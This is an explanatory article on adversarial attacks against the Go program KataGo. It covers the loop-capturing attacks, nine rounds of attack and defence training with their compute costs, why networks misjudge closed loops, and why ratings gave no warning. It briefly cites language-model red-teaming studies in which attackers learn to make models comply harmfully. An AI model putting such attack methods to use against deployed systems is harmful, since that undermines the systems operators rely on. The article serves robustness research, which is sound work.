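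Above the diagonal, adversaries play victims from earlier rounds, and the newer side again usually wins. The adversaries had a much smaller window, and all the games from one round dropped out of it during the next. They still beat the old victims, which suggests that each new attack exploits weaknesses that the earlier victims shared with the latest one.

The grid contains no rock-paper-scissors cycles. Below the diagonal, victim 9 beats every earlier adversary, but those results alone don't show that the defence worked, because the adversaries are all fixed attacks from victim 9's own training.

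The victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even against the adversaries they were trained to beat. Each new victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, but it still lost a significant fraction at 16 visits and remained vulnerable with fewer. In round 9, longer training raised the victim's win rate at 8 visits from 49% to 74%. Its win rate at 300 visits stayed at around 97%, which is low against an opponent that plays so badly.

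Adversaries 5, 6 and 8 did poorly on the diagonal once their victims had 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues doubt that those victims had become robust, because adversary 9 beats all of them even at 4,096 visits. They think the weaker adversaries more likely had too little training or got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

The continuous adversary is a better test of general resistance than the adversaries from the nine rounds, because it was trained against KataGo's official networks and the victims had never played it. Successive victims got steadily better at beating it up to victim 4, but later victims did not improve further. The early rounds therefore gave some protection against an unfamiliar attack. The later rounds may have added none because their adversaries were weak, and the researchers are unsure how much a victim learns from weak opponents.

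### How the attacks changed

All nine adversaries won by capturing loops, but each built them somewhat differently. Adversary 1 kept a small living group inside the loop and got the victim to build a loop with an eye. Adversary 2 made the inner group very large. Adversaries 4 to 6 first claimed territory, then let the victim enter it and cut off a small group at its edge, which ended up inside the loop. Adversaries 7 and 8 built inner groups that contained kos. Adversary 9 did this too at first, then switched to a diamond of four stones around an empty intersection, and the victim surrounded the diamond with a square.

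Someone who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all. The networks had to learn to counter each variation more or less separately, even though the nine rounds gave them far more practice against loops than the official repair had.

### Attacks on the final victim

Adversary 9 won 59% of its games against victim 9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained against a victim using at most 512 visits. In one game at 65,536 visits, the adversary completes its diamond on move 39, and the victim has closed a loop around it by move 80. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop while the victim extends it. The loop is already lost when the adversary completes the encirclement on move 193, and the adversary captures the stones on move 231.

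In the introduction to the 2025 published version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues report a 90% win rate for adversary 9 without stating the number of visits. The figure must come from a setting below 4,096 visits. The setting was probably 512 or close to it, since adversary 9's training ended there and the researchers report results for their other attacks on victim 9 at the same setting.

Adversary 9 benefited from the whole sequence of earlier adversaries, which an outside attacker would lack. To imitate an outsider, the researchers took the same early version of the original adversary that they had used for the gift adversary and trained it only against victim 9, skipping victims 1 to 8. The resulting "atari adversary" was trained with less than 5% of the victim's compute and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. It won 13% even without any search of its own. Its win rate was only 4%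 when the victim used 4,096 visits.

This adversary also learned to capture loops, though it had not started with that strategy. It gets the victim to include several bamboo joints in its loop. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-crossing gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two empty crossings in the gap, the owner plays on the other, and the pairs stay connected. The joint is normally strong, but each such connection fills one of the group's own liberties.

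In one game, the adversary encloses a loop of this kind for more than 100 moves, leaving many of its own stones in atari, then on move 217 starts threatening to split the joints. The victim connects on moves 218, 220 and 222. The last connection leaves the loop with a single liberty, and the adversary captures everything on move 223. The victim could have saved itself by capturing some of the stones in atari instead.

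Surprisingly, a search of 512 visits misses a capture one move away. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Beyond the Board* suggests that the network might rate the dangerous line so low that the search finds the capture only with a very large number of visits. The adversary's much lower win rate at 4,096 visits fits this explanation.

The researchers also trained a "stall adversary" against victim 9, starting from the finished version of the original adversary. It passes for its first few moves, then builds a loop much like the original one. When the adversary passes as Black, the victim could pass too and win by komi, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. The researchers expect that an adversary trained with it off would have found a different loop attack. The stall adversary won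 91% of its games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096.

| Target | Adversary | Total training (GPU-days) | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Original | 2,223 | – | 97% | – |
| Victim 9 | Atari | 1,401 | 81% | 4% | – |
| Victim 9 | Stall | 2,434 | 91% | 5% | – |
| Victim 9 | Adversary 9 | 7,337 | – | 59% | 42% |

### Did the defence help?

The defence was meant to leave no effective attacks, and it failed. Each of the three new adversaries beat victim 9 most of the time in at least one setting. All three also used loops, which the entire training had focused on.

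The defence made attacks harder when the victim searched a lot. Against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, the original adversary won 64.6% of its games after 750 GPU-days of training. The atari adversary trained for almost twice as long and won 4% against victim 9 at the same number of visits. Victim 9 also overcomes the atari adversary fairly efficiently when given more visits, so it has inference-compute robustness against that adversary, but not against adversary 9.

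With little search, the defence gave hardly any protection. At 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games after about 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the 2022 network. Attacking victim 9 took more compute than attacking an undefended KataGo mainly at high search, although *Beyond the Board* states without qualification that new attacks took more.

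Even the protection at high search is uncertain, because the evidence for it comes partly from two training runs that stalled. The original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, and Tseng and colleagues say the atari adversary's training curve is consistent with either a permanent plateau or a similar jump later.

The researchers could not work out what makes an attack succeed against a network using a lot of search. More training compute may help, and the starting point may also matter. Adversary 9 and the continuous adversary both started from adversaries that already beat strong networks using a lot of search, while the gift and atari adversaries started from the early version and worked only against less search. But the stall adversary and the big adversary both started from late versions and followed similar curricula, and only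 the big adversary succeeded against a lot of search. The researchers also started an adversary from the 2022 network itself, which plays far better than the other starting points. Its win rate against the 2022 network stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other runs had shown clear progress.

Adversary 9 also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network from KataGo's official repair, although it had never played that network in training. The two defences used different methods and different examples of loops, but they seem to share some weaknesses.

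### The cost of attack and defence

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The adversary total includes only 238 GPU-days for Adversary 1, the researchers' estimate for an efficient run. The actual run took 703 because they ran too few games at once. With that figure, the ratio is nearly 20 to 1.

Several features of the procedure help explain the gap. The victim starts as a superhuman player and only needs to learn how to respond to one frozen opponent, which plays in much the same way every game. The correct responses are also simple. The adversary has to discover a method that works, and at first it may win almost no games to learn from. As it improves, it faces a victim that searches more, so each training game takes more compute. In round 4, where finding an attack was hardest, the adversary used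 about 150 times as much compute as the victim.

A defender may still use more resources overall than an attacker. The defender here also had to find the attacks, while a real attacker would need only one that works.

The figure of 26% for adversary 9 also needs some explanation. Tseng and colleagues charge victim 9 with everything that went into it:

| Part of victim 9's training | GPU-days |
|---|---|
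| 2022 network | 21,681 |
| Original adversary | 2,223 |
| Adversaries 1 to 8 | about 4,110 |
| Victims 1 to 9 | 282 |
| **Total** | **28,296** |

The 7,337 GPU-days reported for adversary 9 cover the original adversary and all nine rounds of attack training. That is 26% of the victim's total, but about 6,330 of those GPU-days are also counted in the victim's total. Someone who already had adversary 8 would have needed only the last 1,005, or 3.6% of the victim's total. An outsider would not have the earlier adversaries, and would have the earlier victims only if the developer published them. The compute used for the atari adversary is a better guide to what an outsider would need, but that attack works only at lower levels of search. The stall adversary succeeded with the least compute, needing 211 GPU-days beyond those used for the original adversary to win 91% of its games at 512 visits.

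### Proposed improvements

The project's home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls the ease of defending against any fixed attack the one positive signal in the results. If each defence takes little compute, defending against a large enough collection of attacks might protect the program fully. The obstacle is the compute needed to find those attacks. The nine rounds took about 5,400 GPU-days. If finding an attack had taken no more compute than defending against it, the same total would have covered about 86 rounds.

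More rounds would help only if the attacks differed enough from one another. Each adversary in the nine rounds started from the previous one and trained against a single line of victims, which did little to encourage new kinds of attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) offers some evidence for a different arrangement. It describes a language model that learns to attack other models while they learn to resist it, so the attacker moves on to another strategy when a defender learns to block the last one. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it improved mainly against the defender it trained with and did worse against others. Training it against several defenders at once produced more varied attacks. A Go version could train adversaries against several KataGo networks from different starting points.

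*CHASE* (2026) reports three rounds of similar training for a language model and tests it on five attack methods left out of the training. The average score for harmful compliance fell from 0.272 after the first round to 0.162 after the second and 0.115 after the third, so protection against unfamiliar attacks kept growing, but more slowly. The Go victims also improved more and more slowly against the continuous adversary, then stopped improving. The hardest of the five methods to suppress was one that adapts to the model's replies over several turns, which also fits the Go results.

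Attacks might take less computation if the attacker no longer had to play whole games. In latent adversarial training, the attacker disturbs the numbers inside the network directly, and the network learns to give good answers despite the disturbance. A defender can do this because it has full access to its own network. For KataGo, this might mean pushing its internal representation of a position towards one where it misjudges a loop, without finding the couple of hundred moves that lead there. Relaxed adversarial training, a related method, lets the attacker describe a kind of situation in which the system would fail without having to produce a real example. Tseng and colleagues suggest both methods but did not test them. An internal disturbance may not correspond to any position that could occur on a board, in which case the network would be trained against dangers that don't exist.

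Tseng and colleagues also propose defences that update the program during use, while adversaries are still learning to exploit it, instead of leaving it frozen. An adversary plays hundreds of thousands of similar games in training, and an operator who saw them could recognise the pattern and retrain the program before the attack was ready. But this works only if the attacker has to train through the operator's service. Anyone can download KataGo and train against a private copy, in which case the operator would learn of the attack only after losing to it.

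All these proposals add attacks to self-play training, but Tseng and colleagues also suggest replacing self-play with methods that might discover strategies like the loop attack on their own.

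## Why the programs misjudge closed loops

Whether replacing self-play would help depends on why Go programs misjudge closed loops. Researchers first suspected convolutional networks, which KataGo and its open-source rivals used, and then self-play. Later experiments suggest that neither alone explains the error, and that the rarity of vulnerable loops in ordinary games matters at least as much.

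### Counting liberties around a loop

A convolutional network computes the values for each crossing in a layer from that crossing and its immediate neighbours in the layer before, so information travels one step per layer. To work out how many liberties a long group has, the network has to carry a count from stone to stone.

Posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu said he thinks the error arises from the method a network probably learns for counting a group's eyes and liberties. The method starts anywhere in the group, follows the stones in every direction, and stops where the group ends. A loop has no end, so the count keeps going around it and includes the same liberties two, three or four times.

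In a longer explanation on LessWrong, Wu suggests that the network keeps a separate running total of liberties for each direction. If the total from the east is three and the stone has one liberty of its own, the network would pass four to the west.

Suppose a loop of 20 stones has four liberties, next to the stones 3, 8, 13 and 18 steps clockwise from a chosen starting stone. The enemy stones around the loop have six liberties, so the loop should lose a race. In each layer, the network extends its count by one stone in both directions. The table gives the total at the starting stone for the loop and for an open chain with the same four liberties, made by replacing the stone on the far side of the loop with an enemy stone.

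| Layers | Open chain | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 4 | 12 |
| 40 | 4 | 16 |

In the open chain, the count reaches both ends and stays at four. In the loop, it is correct after ten layers, when the counts spreading in each direction meet on the far side, but then it keeps growing. By layer 20 it is above six, so the network predicts that the loop will win a capturing race that it will lose. The 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers, enough for the count to circle a loop of this size more than once.

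To count a loop's liberties correctly, the network would have to track where each one came from or which part of the loop it had already covered. That is harder to learn and uses more capacity. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings appear constantly in its training data.

Wu checked the role of the loop by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When Wu broke the loop, the error disappeared, even if the inner group remained surrounded. It made no difference whether the loop's liberties were mostly on the outside or mostly shared with the inner group. The LessWrong post questioned whether double counting fully explains the error, because KataGo solves simpler problems involving interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, since KataGo goes wrong only when a large loop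 is also present.

These edits are good evidence that the loop triggers the error, but they don't show that the network counts in this way, because any method that relies on a group having ends would also fail on a loop. A sharper test would compare loops of different lengths with the same number of liberties. If the network counts in this way, it should rate the longer loops as less safe. In the example above, a loop of 40 stones with four evenly spread liberties would reach a count of only about eight after 40 layers. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right, including the role of scarce training data.

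Go Magic's later interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, adds two complications. First, KataGo's network is not purely local. AlphaZero's original network had only convolutional layers, which made it slow to connect a fight in one corner with, say, ko threats in another. Wu therefore added components that gather information from the whole board within a single layer. These may not help much with loops, because a summary of the whole board does not show which liberties belong to which group.

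The second complication is that another rule of thumb fails on loops. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, and real otherwise. Go players know an exception called the two-headed dragon, a looped group that lives although both its eyes look false. People also get this wrong at first, but Wu says they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

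The false-eye rule makes a loop look weaker than it is, whereas double counting makes it look stronger. KataGo loses to the loop attack because it rates its loop as safe, so the false-eye rule cannot by itself explain those losses. The rule does help explain why loops are hard to learn, since a network that learned to rate all loops as weaker would misjudge the ones that live. In the interview, Wu says people are "not entirely sure" why networks make these mistakes.

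### Why training left the error in place

According to lightvector, the simple count works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games. Even when a large loop appears, the network's evaluation is often right by luck, because the loop has plenty of liberties anyway or its false-looking eyes keep it alive. Examples that would expose the error are rare. A notable one comes up in top professional play only every few years, and it usually makes the Go news.

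Misjudging doomed loops adds little to the error that training reduces, as a rough calculation shows. That error is an average over all positions, often measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual result. Suppose one position in 10,000 contains a doomed loop, and the network gives the losing side a 99% chance of winning. Its error there is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, which adds 0.00046 to the average. The network could reduce the average by the same amount by raising the probability it gives to the correct result in ordinary positions from 70% to about 70.03%. It will do that first if it is easier to learn than a new way of counting.

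The same rarity explains why Wu's repair had an effect with so few seeded games, which initially made up 0.08% of the total. If vulnerable loops had come up naturally in 0.1% of games, Wu's upper estimate, the seeded games would have less than doubled the network's supply of examples. Wu inferred from the rapid improvement that the natural rate had been much lower.

### A difference at layer 26

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error inside the 2022 network. They took a position with a loop, changed one stone to break it, and compared the network's activations (the numbers each layer computes) in the two positions. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers covering the board. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. No earlier layer showed a comparable pattern.

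They then compared the 2022 network with a later one that had trained on Wu's loop positions. On the position with the loop, this training had changed the same channels in roughly the way that breaking the loop did.

This links the channels to the error but does not show what they compute. They might hold a liberty count, or an estimate of the group's safety computed some other way. To show that the channels cause the error, researchers would have to overwrite the channels' values in a position with a loop and see whether KataGo's evaluation improved. The depth of the layer fits Wu's hypothesis, since a count needs many layers to travel around a large loop, but it equally fits any other explanation in which the network must first take in the whole group. Wang and colleagues present the finding as a lead for further work.

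In the discussion where Wu set out the hypothesis, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. The researcher added that a group working on a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress.

### A transformer makes the same mistake

If the trouble comes from passing information only between neighbours, a network without that restriction might avoid it. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind large language models, can combine information from any two parts of the board. Wu had no idea in early 2023 whether a transformer would judge loops better, and knew of nobody who had tried one in Go.

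Tseng and colleagues trained one to find out. They followed a recipe similar to KataGo's but replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a type of network originally designed for images. The network had 16 layers and learned only from its own self-play games. Training took 563 GPU-days, about 2.6% of what they estimate the 2022 network took.

The resulting program was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same computation per move, but still very strong. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, estimates its Elo rating at 3877 with 32,768 visits, level with the best humans. The program ranked among the top players on KGS and, using 65,536 visits, won two of three games against professionals.

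The transformer lost the other game after the professional Ryan Li played the flying dagger, a complicated corner sequence that had troubled earlier programs. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a rematch, and the transformer won. KataGo had learned to handle the flying dagger from positions that Wu added by hand, which the transformer was never trained on. So the transformer shared at least two weaknesses with earlier convolutional programs, one in this opening and one with loops.

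The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. That rate is low, but remarkable for a beginner-level player that had trained only against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer, and it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters as many as training the transformer. The result is therefore better evidence about the cause of the flaw than about how little compute an attack needs.

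The fine-tuned adversary tends to fill most of the board and build small groups inside the loop. In one game, it finishes its inner group by move 49, and the transformer closes a loop around it on move 248. On move 255 the transformer captures the inner group, which would normally save the loop, but the adversary builds another group in the empty space. By move 283 the loop is lost, and the adversary captures it on move 335.

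Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. He built a loosely surrounded square by move 56, gave his outer stones plenty of liberties, and had trapped the loop by move 208.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, since a transformer without convolution also has it. But their experiment does not rule out that convolution makes a difference, because the transformer and KataGo's networks also differed in size, training and strength. The researchers acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might judge loops correctly.

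Wu's hypothesis may also hold in a modified form. A transformer can compare distant stones directly, but it still has to determine which of them belong to the same group, which depends on the chain of stones between them. It might learn to follow the chain step by step, and so make a similar counting error. The experiment does not test this.

### A hybrid network trained on human games

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found that the type of network does matter. (This Wu is Tai-Lin Wu, not KataGo's developer.) They combined the two designs, placing a transformer block after every few convolutional ones, and compared the hybrid with a purely convolutional network. Both had ten blocks and learned from a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server.

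The test used 24 positions, each with a loop already on the board, from games that Wang and colleagues published. Each network played every position 30 times against the original adversary, which made 720 games per network. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games and the hybrid lost 23.9%.

The networks also predicted who would own the stones in these loops at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Always predicting 0, meaning undecided, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong much of the time. The hybrid was much less wrong, but on average it still did no better than predicting 0 every time.

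The hybrid also did better with ladders, which are long diagonal chases. A small extra output, trained on top of each network to predict whether the chased stones would escape, was right 80% of the time for the hybrid and 59% for the convolutional network. Connecting distant parts of the board therefore seems to help with ladders as well as loops.

This is not evidence that the hybrid would resist a real attack, because it faced only an adversary trained against KataGo, and nobody in the study fine-tuned that adversary against the hybrid. KataGo's repaired networks also beat the original adversary and then lost to fine-tuned ones. The hybrid was also far from superhuman. In ordinary play against four small, early KataGo networks, it won 61% of its games and the convolutional network won 54%.

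The purely convolutional network may be the more informative of the two because it had never trained by self-play and still misjudged the loops badly.

| Network | Type | Learned from | Lost to the original adversary | Lost to an adversary fine-tuned against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Convolutional | Self-play | 97% at 4,096 visits | – |
| Tseng and colleagues' transformer | Transformer | Self-play | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |
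| Ju and colleagues' baseline | Convolutional | Human games | 70%, starting with a loop on the board | – |
| Ju and colleagues' hybrid | Mixed | Human games | 24%, starting with a loop on the board | – |

The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because much of the attack is already complete when the adversary starts with a loop on the board.

### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo's move to transformers in mid-2026 removed one doubt about the earlier experiment, whether a transformer could play Go as well as a convolutional network. AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, switched to KataGo's strongest transformer soon after its release. It kept the same number of playouts (a measure of search similar to visits) and reports significantly stronger analysis, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, at essentially the same speed.

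AI Sensei does not mention loops, and its report is not enough to determine how the new network handles them. Complicated fights are common in ordinary games, so a network can improve at them without learning anything about loops. Convolutional KataGo networks had also become steadily stronger while their weakness with loops remained.

Even a good result on existing loop positions would be hard to interpret, because KataGo's training has included such positions since December 2022 and the improvement might come from those examples rather than the new design. A fair comparison would require training a transformer and a convolutional network of similar strength on the same games, then training a new adversary against each.

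### Both sides share the blind spot

With convolution apparently ruled out, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays itself has an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions. If it wrongly rates a loop as safe, it has no reason to attack the loop when playing one side or defend it when playing the other. The loop then often survives to the end of the game, and the result confirms the mistaken judgement.

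Suppose an attacker can capture a loop only by playing five moves that the network rates as pointless, and that the network plays each of them one time in twenty. It will play all five in about one of every 3.2 million attempts. In the other games the loop survives, which trains the network to rate such loops as safe. Real games are less extreme, because players sometimes fill liberties for other reasons and KataGo's search finds captures that are only a few moves away. But the network still trains on far fewer captured loops than it would against an opponent skilled at attacking them.

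Misjudging closed loops is a different failure from the rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which each new version forgets how to beat an old one. Some specialists consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play does not produce unexploitable players, according to the 2023 paper's team in the LessWrong discussion. The textbook example is the cycle, but KataGo shows little sign of one. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, each network still beat the old adversaries. The loop attack worked because no version of KataGo had used it, so retaining the ability to beat old versions would not have helped.

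KataGo's repair supports the idea that ordinary self-play fails to reach the positions the network needs to learn from. The games seeded with loop positions were also self-play, and KataGo learned from them. Once a loop is on the board and close to capture, the search can find the winning moves, and the network learns from the result.

Ju and colleagues' convolutional network is evidence that self-play is not the only cause. It learned from games between people, who can recognise a threatened loop, yet it had the same weakness. People rarely leave large loops open to capture, so their games, like self-play games, contain few examples. Self-play has the particular disadvantage that generating more games of the same kind does not supply the missing examples.

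The adversary's network is convolutional and has only six blocks, yet its predictions in loop games were steadier than KataGo's and less often confidently wrong. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of games against an opponent that could be led into building loops. It may have learned only how KataGo behaves in such positions and not how to count liberties. Still, a small convolutional network can evidently learn something useful about loops from enough examples.

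In the forum thread where lightvector explained the problem, one user passed on a suggestion to train KataGo partly on toroidal Go, in which the left edge of the board joins the right and the top joins the bottom. Groups connect back to themselves more often in this variant, so KataGo would get more practice with loops without anyone having to design positions. But the network might again learn the cases that arise there and fail on others, as it did with the seeded games.

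### Alternatives to self-play

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a training method that searches for new strategies deliberately. It keeps a population of players and works out an equilibrium among them, meaning a mix of the existing players that no other mix of them can exploit. It then trains a new player to beat that mix, adds it to the population, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from a player that always chooses rock, this takes three rounds:

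| Round | Population | Equilibrium mix | Best reply to the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | All rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | All paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | No reply gains anything |

A new player only has to beat the current mix to join the population, so in Go a loop attacker could join even though it plays badly against everyone else. Later players would then have to cope with it. Ordinary self-play does not add weak specialists like this to the pool of opponents.

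The reply is hard to find. The original loop adversary needed 2,223 GPU-days, a carefully staged series of opponents, and a search that used the victim's own network. The nine rounds of attack and defence somewhat resembled a simplified PSRO, and new adversaries still beat the final network. A full PSRO would weigh all the earlier players against one another and might train more varied attackers, but each attacker would still take a lot of computing.

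In theory, PSRO runs until no reply can gain anything, but in practice researchers would have to stop when training failed to find a successful reply. That failure is only weak evidence that no such reply exists. Wang and colleagues suggest that PSRO and other population methods, such as the league of players used to train AlphaStar, may be more robust than self-play, though they require more computation.

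Other methods are designed to approach an equilibrium directly. For each decision, counterfactual regret minimisation keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, and shifts play towards the alternatives with the highest totals. Programs using it have beaten professional poker players, but Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to apply to games with very many positions.

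DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, avoids that limit. Stratego's game tree is about 10^175 times larger than Go's. DeepNash's training penalises a player for straying too far from a reference strategy, so learning settles on one strategy instead of cycling through several. That strategy then becomes the new reference, and training continues.

DeepNash also learns by playing itself, so its method mainly addresses cycling, which KataGo does not seem to suffer from. Stratego players hide their pieces and have to be unpredictable, but Go players see the whole board, so a perfect Go player would never need to randomise. PSRO looks like the better match for KataGo's problem because it trains players to find weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suggest both methods as possible ways to make programs more robust but tested neither.

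Success in smaller games would be limited evidence that either method works. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in small games. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that the largest Go board anyone has rigorously solved is probably 5×5, or possibly 5×6. Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer misjudged loops on boards as small as 11×11, which are still far too large to solve. A program could therefore play perfectly on every solved board and still misjudge loops on a full-sized one.

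## What ratings and average results missed, and which tests can find such flaws

Nobody can solve full-sized Go, so confidence in KataGo has always come from watching it play. By 2022 it had high ratings, a closely related program had beaten top professionals, and players had used it for three years to check their games. None of this gave a usable warning of the loop attack.

### Why the record gave no warning

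KataGo's early reputation came partly from matches against other programs. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, compares KataGo's Elo rating with those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo and describes KataGo as comparable to the best open-source programs. But Leela Zero and ELF share KataGo's blind spot for loops, so matches against them were unlikely to expose it.

Games between KataGo networks have the same limitation, and a mistake that both sides make can be invisible in the results. The forum thread *a rare katago l&d issue* (2021), where "l&d" means "life and death", describes a game KataGo played against itself. On move 172 White blundered and left a large group open to capture. Black missed the chance on move 173 and then resigned, so the result looked like any other win for White. An amateur found the error by accident while trying to work out why Black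 had resigned. The thread does not mention loops, but any misjudgement that both sides share could go unnoticed in the same way.

Wins over professionals tested the programs against opponents who were trying to win by playing well. According to Wang and colleagues, the four players who lost all 20 games to ELF ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world at the time. The loop attack begins with poor moves that give away most of the board, and a professional who didn't already know about the flaw would have no reason to play them.

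Wang and colleagues point out that people on the public KGS server can play the same unchanging bot many times and adapt to it. They can also study its code and weights, so in a sense they can carry out their own attacks. But nobody recorded how many people tried this or how much effort they made, so the absence of a known exploit was hard to interpret.

Users also have reason to doubt their own analysis when it conflicts with that of a far stronger program. The amateur who found the 2021 error was fairly confident of the analysis, but "wouldn't have dared to post this" if KataGo's evaluation had not eventually matched it. KataGo had estimated that White was 30 to 50 points ahead until the amateur played the line to the end. With loops, KataGo's estimate often changes only one move before the capture. A user who spotted the danger earlier would have to trust their own reading over the program's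 estimate for many moves.

KataGo's win estimates gave no warning, since they were typically above 99% in games it was about to lose. Checking those estimates against ordinary results would not have exposed the problem. Suppose a program estimates a 99% chance of winning in each of a million positions and wins from 990,000 of them. Its estimates would be exactly right on average even if 100 of those positions contained a doomed loop and it lost from all 100.

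### A known misjudgement that nobody had turned into an attack

The flaw was partly known before the first paper on attacking KataGo. David Wu, posting as lightvector, wrote that he had tested ELF and Leela Zero on loops "a couple years ago" and seen the same errors. In the thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he dated the first discovery of the weakness to "like 2020 or 2021", at least a year before that paper.

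Wu put loops in the same class as ladders, which Go programs also often misread. He wrote that the adversary was new because someone had automated a program to play for such positions. Wang and colleagues likewise say that nobody knew the weakness "could be consistently exploited", and that they learned of it only after training the adversary.

Before 2022, a few people knew that programs misjudged loops, but nobody had shown that an opponent could bring one about in a real game against a program trying to win. One Go player made the same distinction in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server's forum. This user summed up the attack as surrounding a looped group from inside and outside, then added that how to make KataGo build such a group "is another question". Another user experimented and captured a large group, but still lost the game. Later in the thread, someone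 posted a win against a KataGo bot that used 50 playouts, a setting below the estimated superhuman range.

Developers who rank known flaws by how often they affect ordinary games would put this one near the bottom of the list, which is reasonable when the aim is to make a program stronger. For security, it matters more how much damage the error does and whether an opponent can cause it. The damage was already clear, since losing a large group usually loses the game, but finding out whether an opponent could cause the error required an experiment.

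A later contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS* preferred to call such a flaw a consistent misevaluation, because calling it a weakness makes it sound arbitrary. If a program wrongly evaluates a group as safe, it will neglect the group's defence, and it will also give up on attacking a similar group of its opponent's. Anyone who had the list of misjudged positions could therefore have predicted how KataGo would behave once a loop was on the board, but would still have needed to find moves that led there.

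### What two million games can establish

A long record without failures does justify some confidence, and statistics can put a number on it. Suppose a program fails in a fraction *p* of its games. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent games is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

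By the rule of three, if a program has had no failures in a series of tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests. At any higher rate, a clean record of that length would occur less than one time in twenty. For ELF's 20 wins, the rule gives an upper bound of 15% on the chance of losing, close to the exact value of 13.9%. Wang and colleagues put the lowest plausible win rate at 83%, which is slightly more cautious because it corresponds to a two-sided interval, with 2.5% allowed on each side.

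By mid-2026, KataGo's training website listed 2,034,664 rating games. Suppose, for illustration, that a single network had played them all, that the games were independent, and that someone had checked every game and found no loop blunder. The upper bound on the rate of such blunders would then be 3 divided by 2,034,664, or about one in 678,000 games.

The real record is much weaker evidence. The website lists 944 networks, and each rating game involves two of them, so the average network has played about 4,311 games. For one network, the bound rises to about one in 1,440, or 0.07%. Wu estimated that vulnerable loops arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. If the true rate is below 0.07%, an average network could lose every game with such a loop without contradicting a clean record of that length. Nobody checked the games for loop blunders either. If vulnerable loops did arise in 0.1%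 of them, about 2,000 of the two million games would contain one, recorded only as an ordinary win or loss.

Even the idealised bound would not apply to an opponent who looks for the failure. The failure rate is the product of two numbers:

$$p = q \cdot f$$

Here *q* is the share of games in which a vulnerable loop arises, and *f* is the chance that the program then loses because of it. A clean record limits only the product. The table uses invented values to show what happens when the opponent changes and the program does not:

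| Opponent | *q* | *f* | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary players | 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | about 1 in 1,030,000 |
| A player who aims for loops | close to 1 | 97% | about 97% |

The failure rate in the first row is below the bound of one in 678,000. At that rate, two million games would contain about two failures on average, with roughly a 14% chance of none. A program that loses almost every time someone attacks it could therefore still show no failures in two million games.

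More games of the same kind don't solve this. If KataGo's 95 million training games had also been free of loop blunders, the bound would fall to about one in 32 million, but the second row of the table would stay the same. A user in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* explained that random play does not produce these positions because "they need purpose, not randomness".

Very few attackers are enough to make the bound wrong. If each wins 97% of the time, the overall failure rate passes one in 678,000 once attackers play more than about one game in 660,000. The assumption of independent games also fails, because someone who has beaten a frozen program once can use the same method again, so one failure makes the next more likely.

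### Three claims a certificate might make

"KataGo is superhuman" can mean several things. A certificate would have to separate at least three of these claims, because evidence for one may provide almost no support for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | KataGo's position |
|---|---|---|
| It is strong on average | Results against varied opponents, some of known strength | Well supported |
| It rarely fails in normal use | A large sample of that use and an independent way to recognise failures | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
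| It cannot be cheaply made to fail | Attacks developed against this version, with stated access and budget | False for every version that researchers have seriously attacked |

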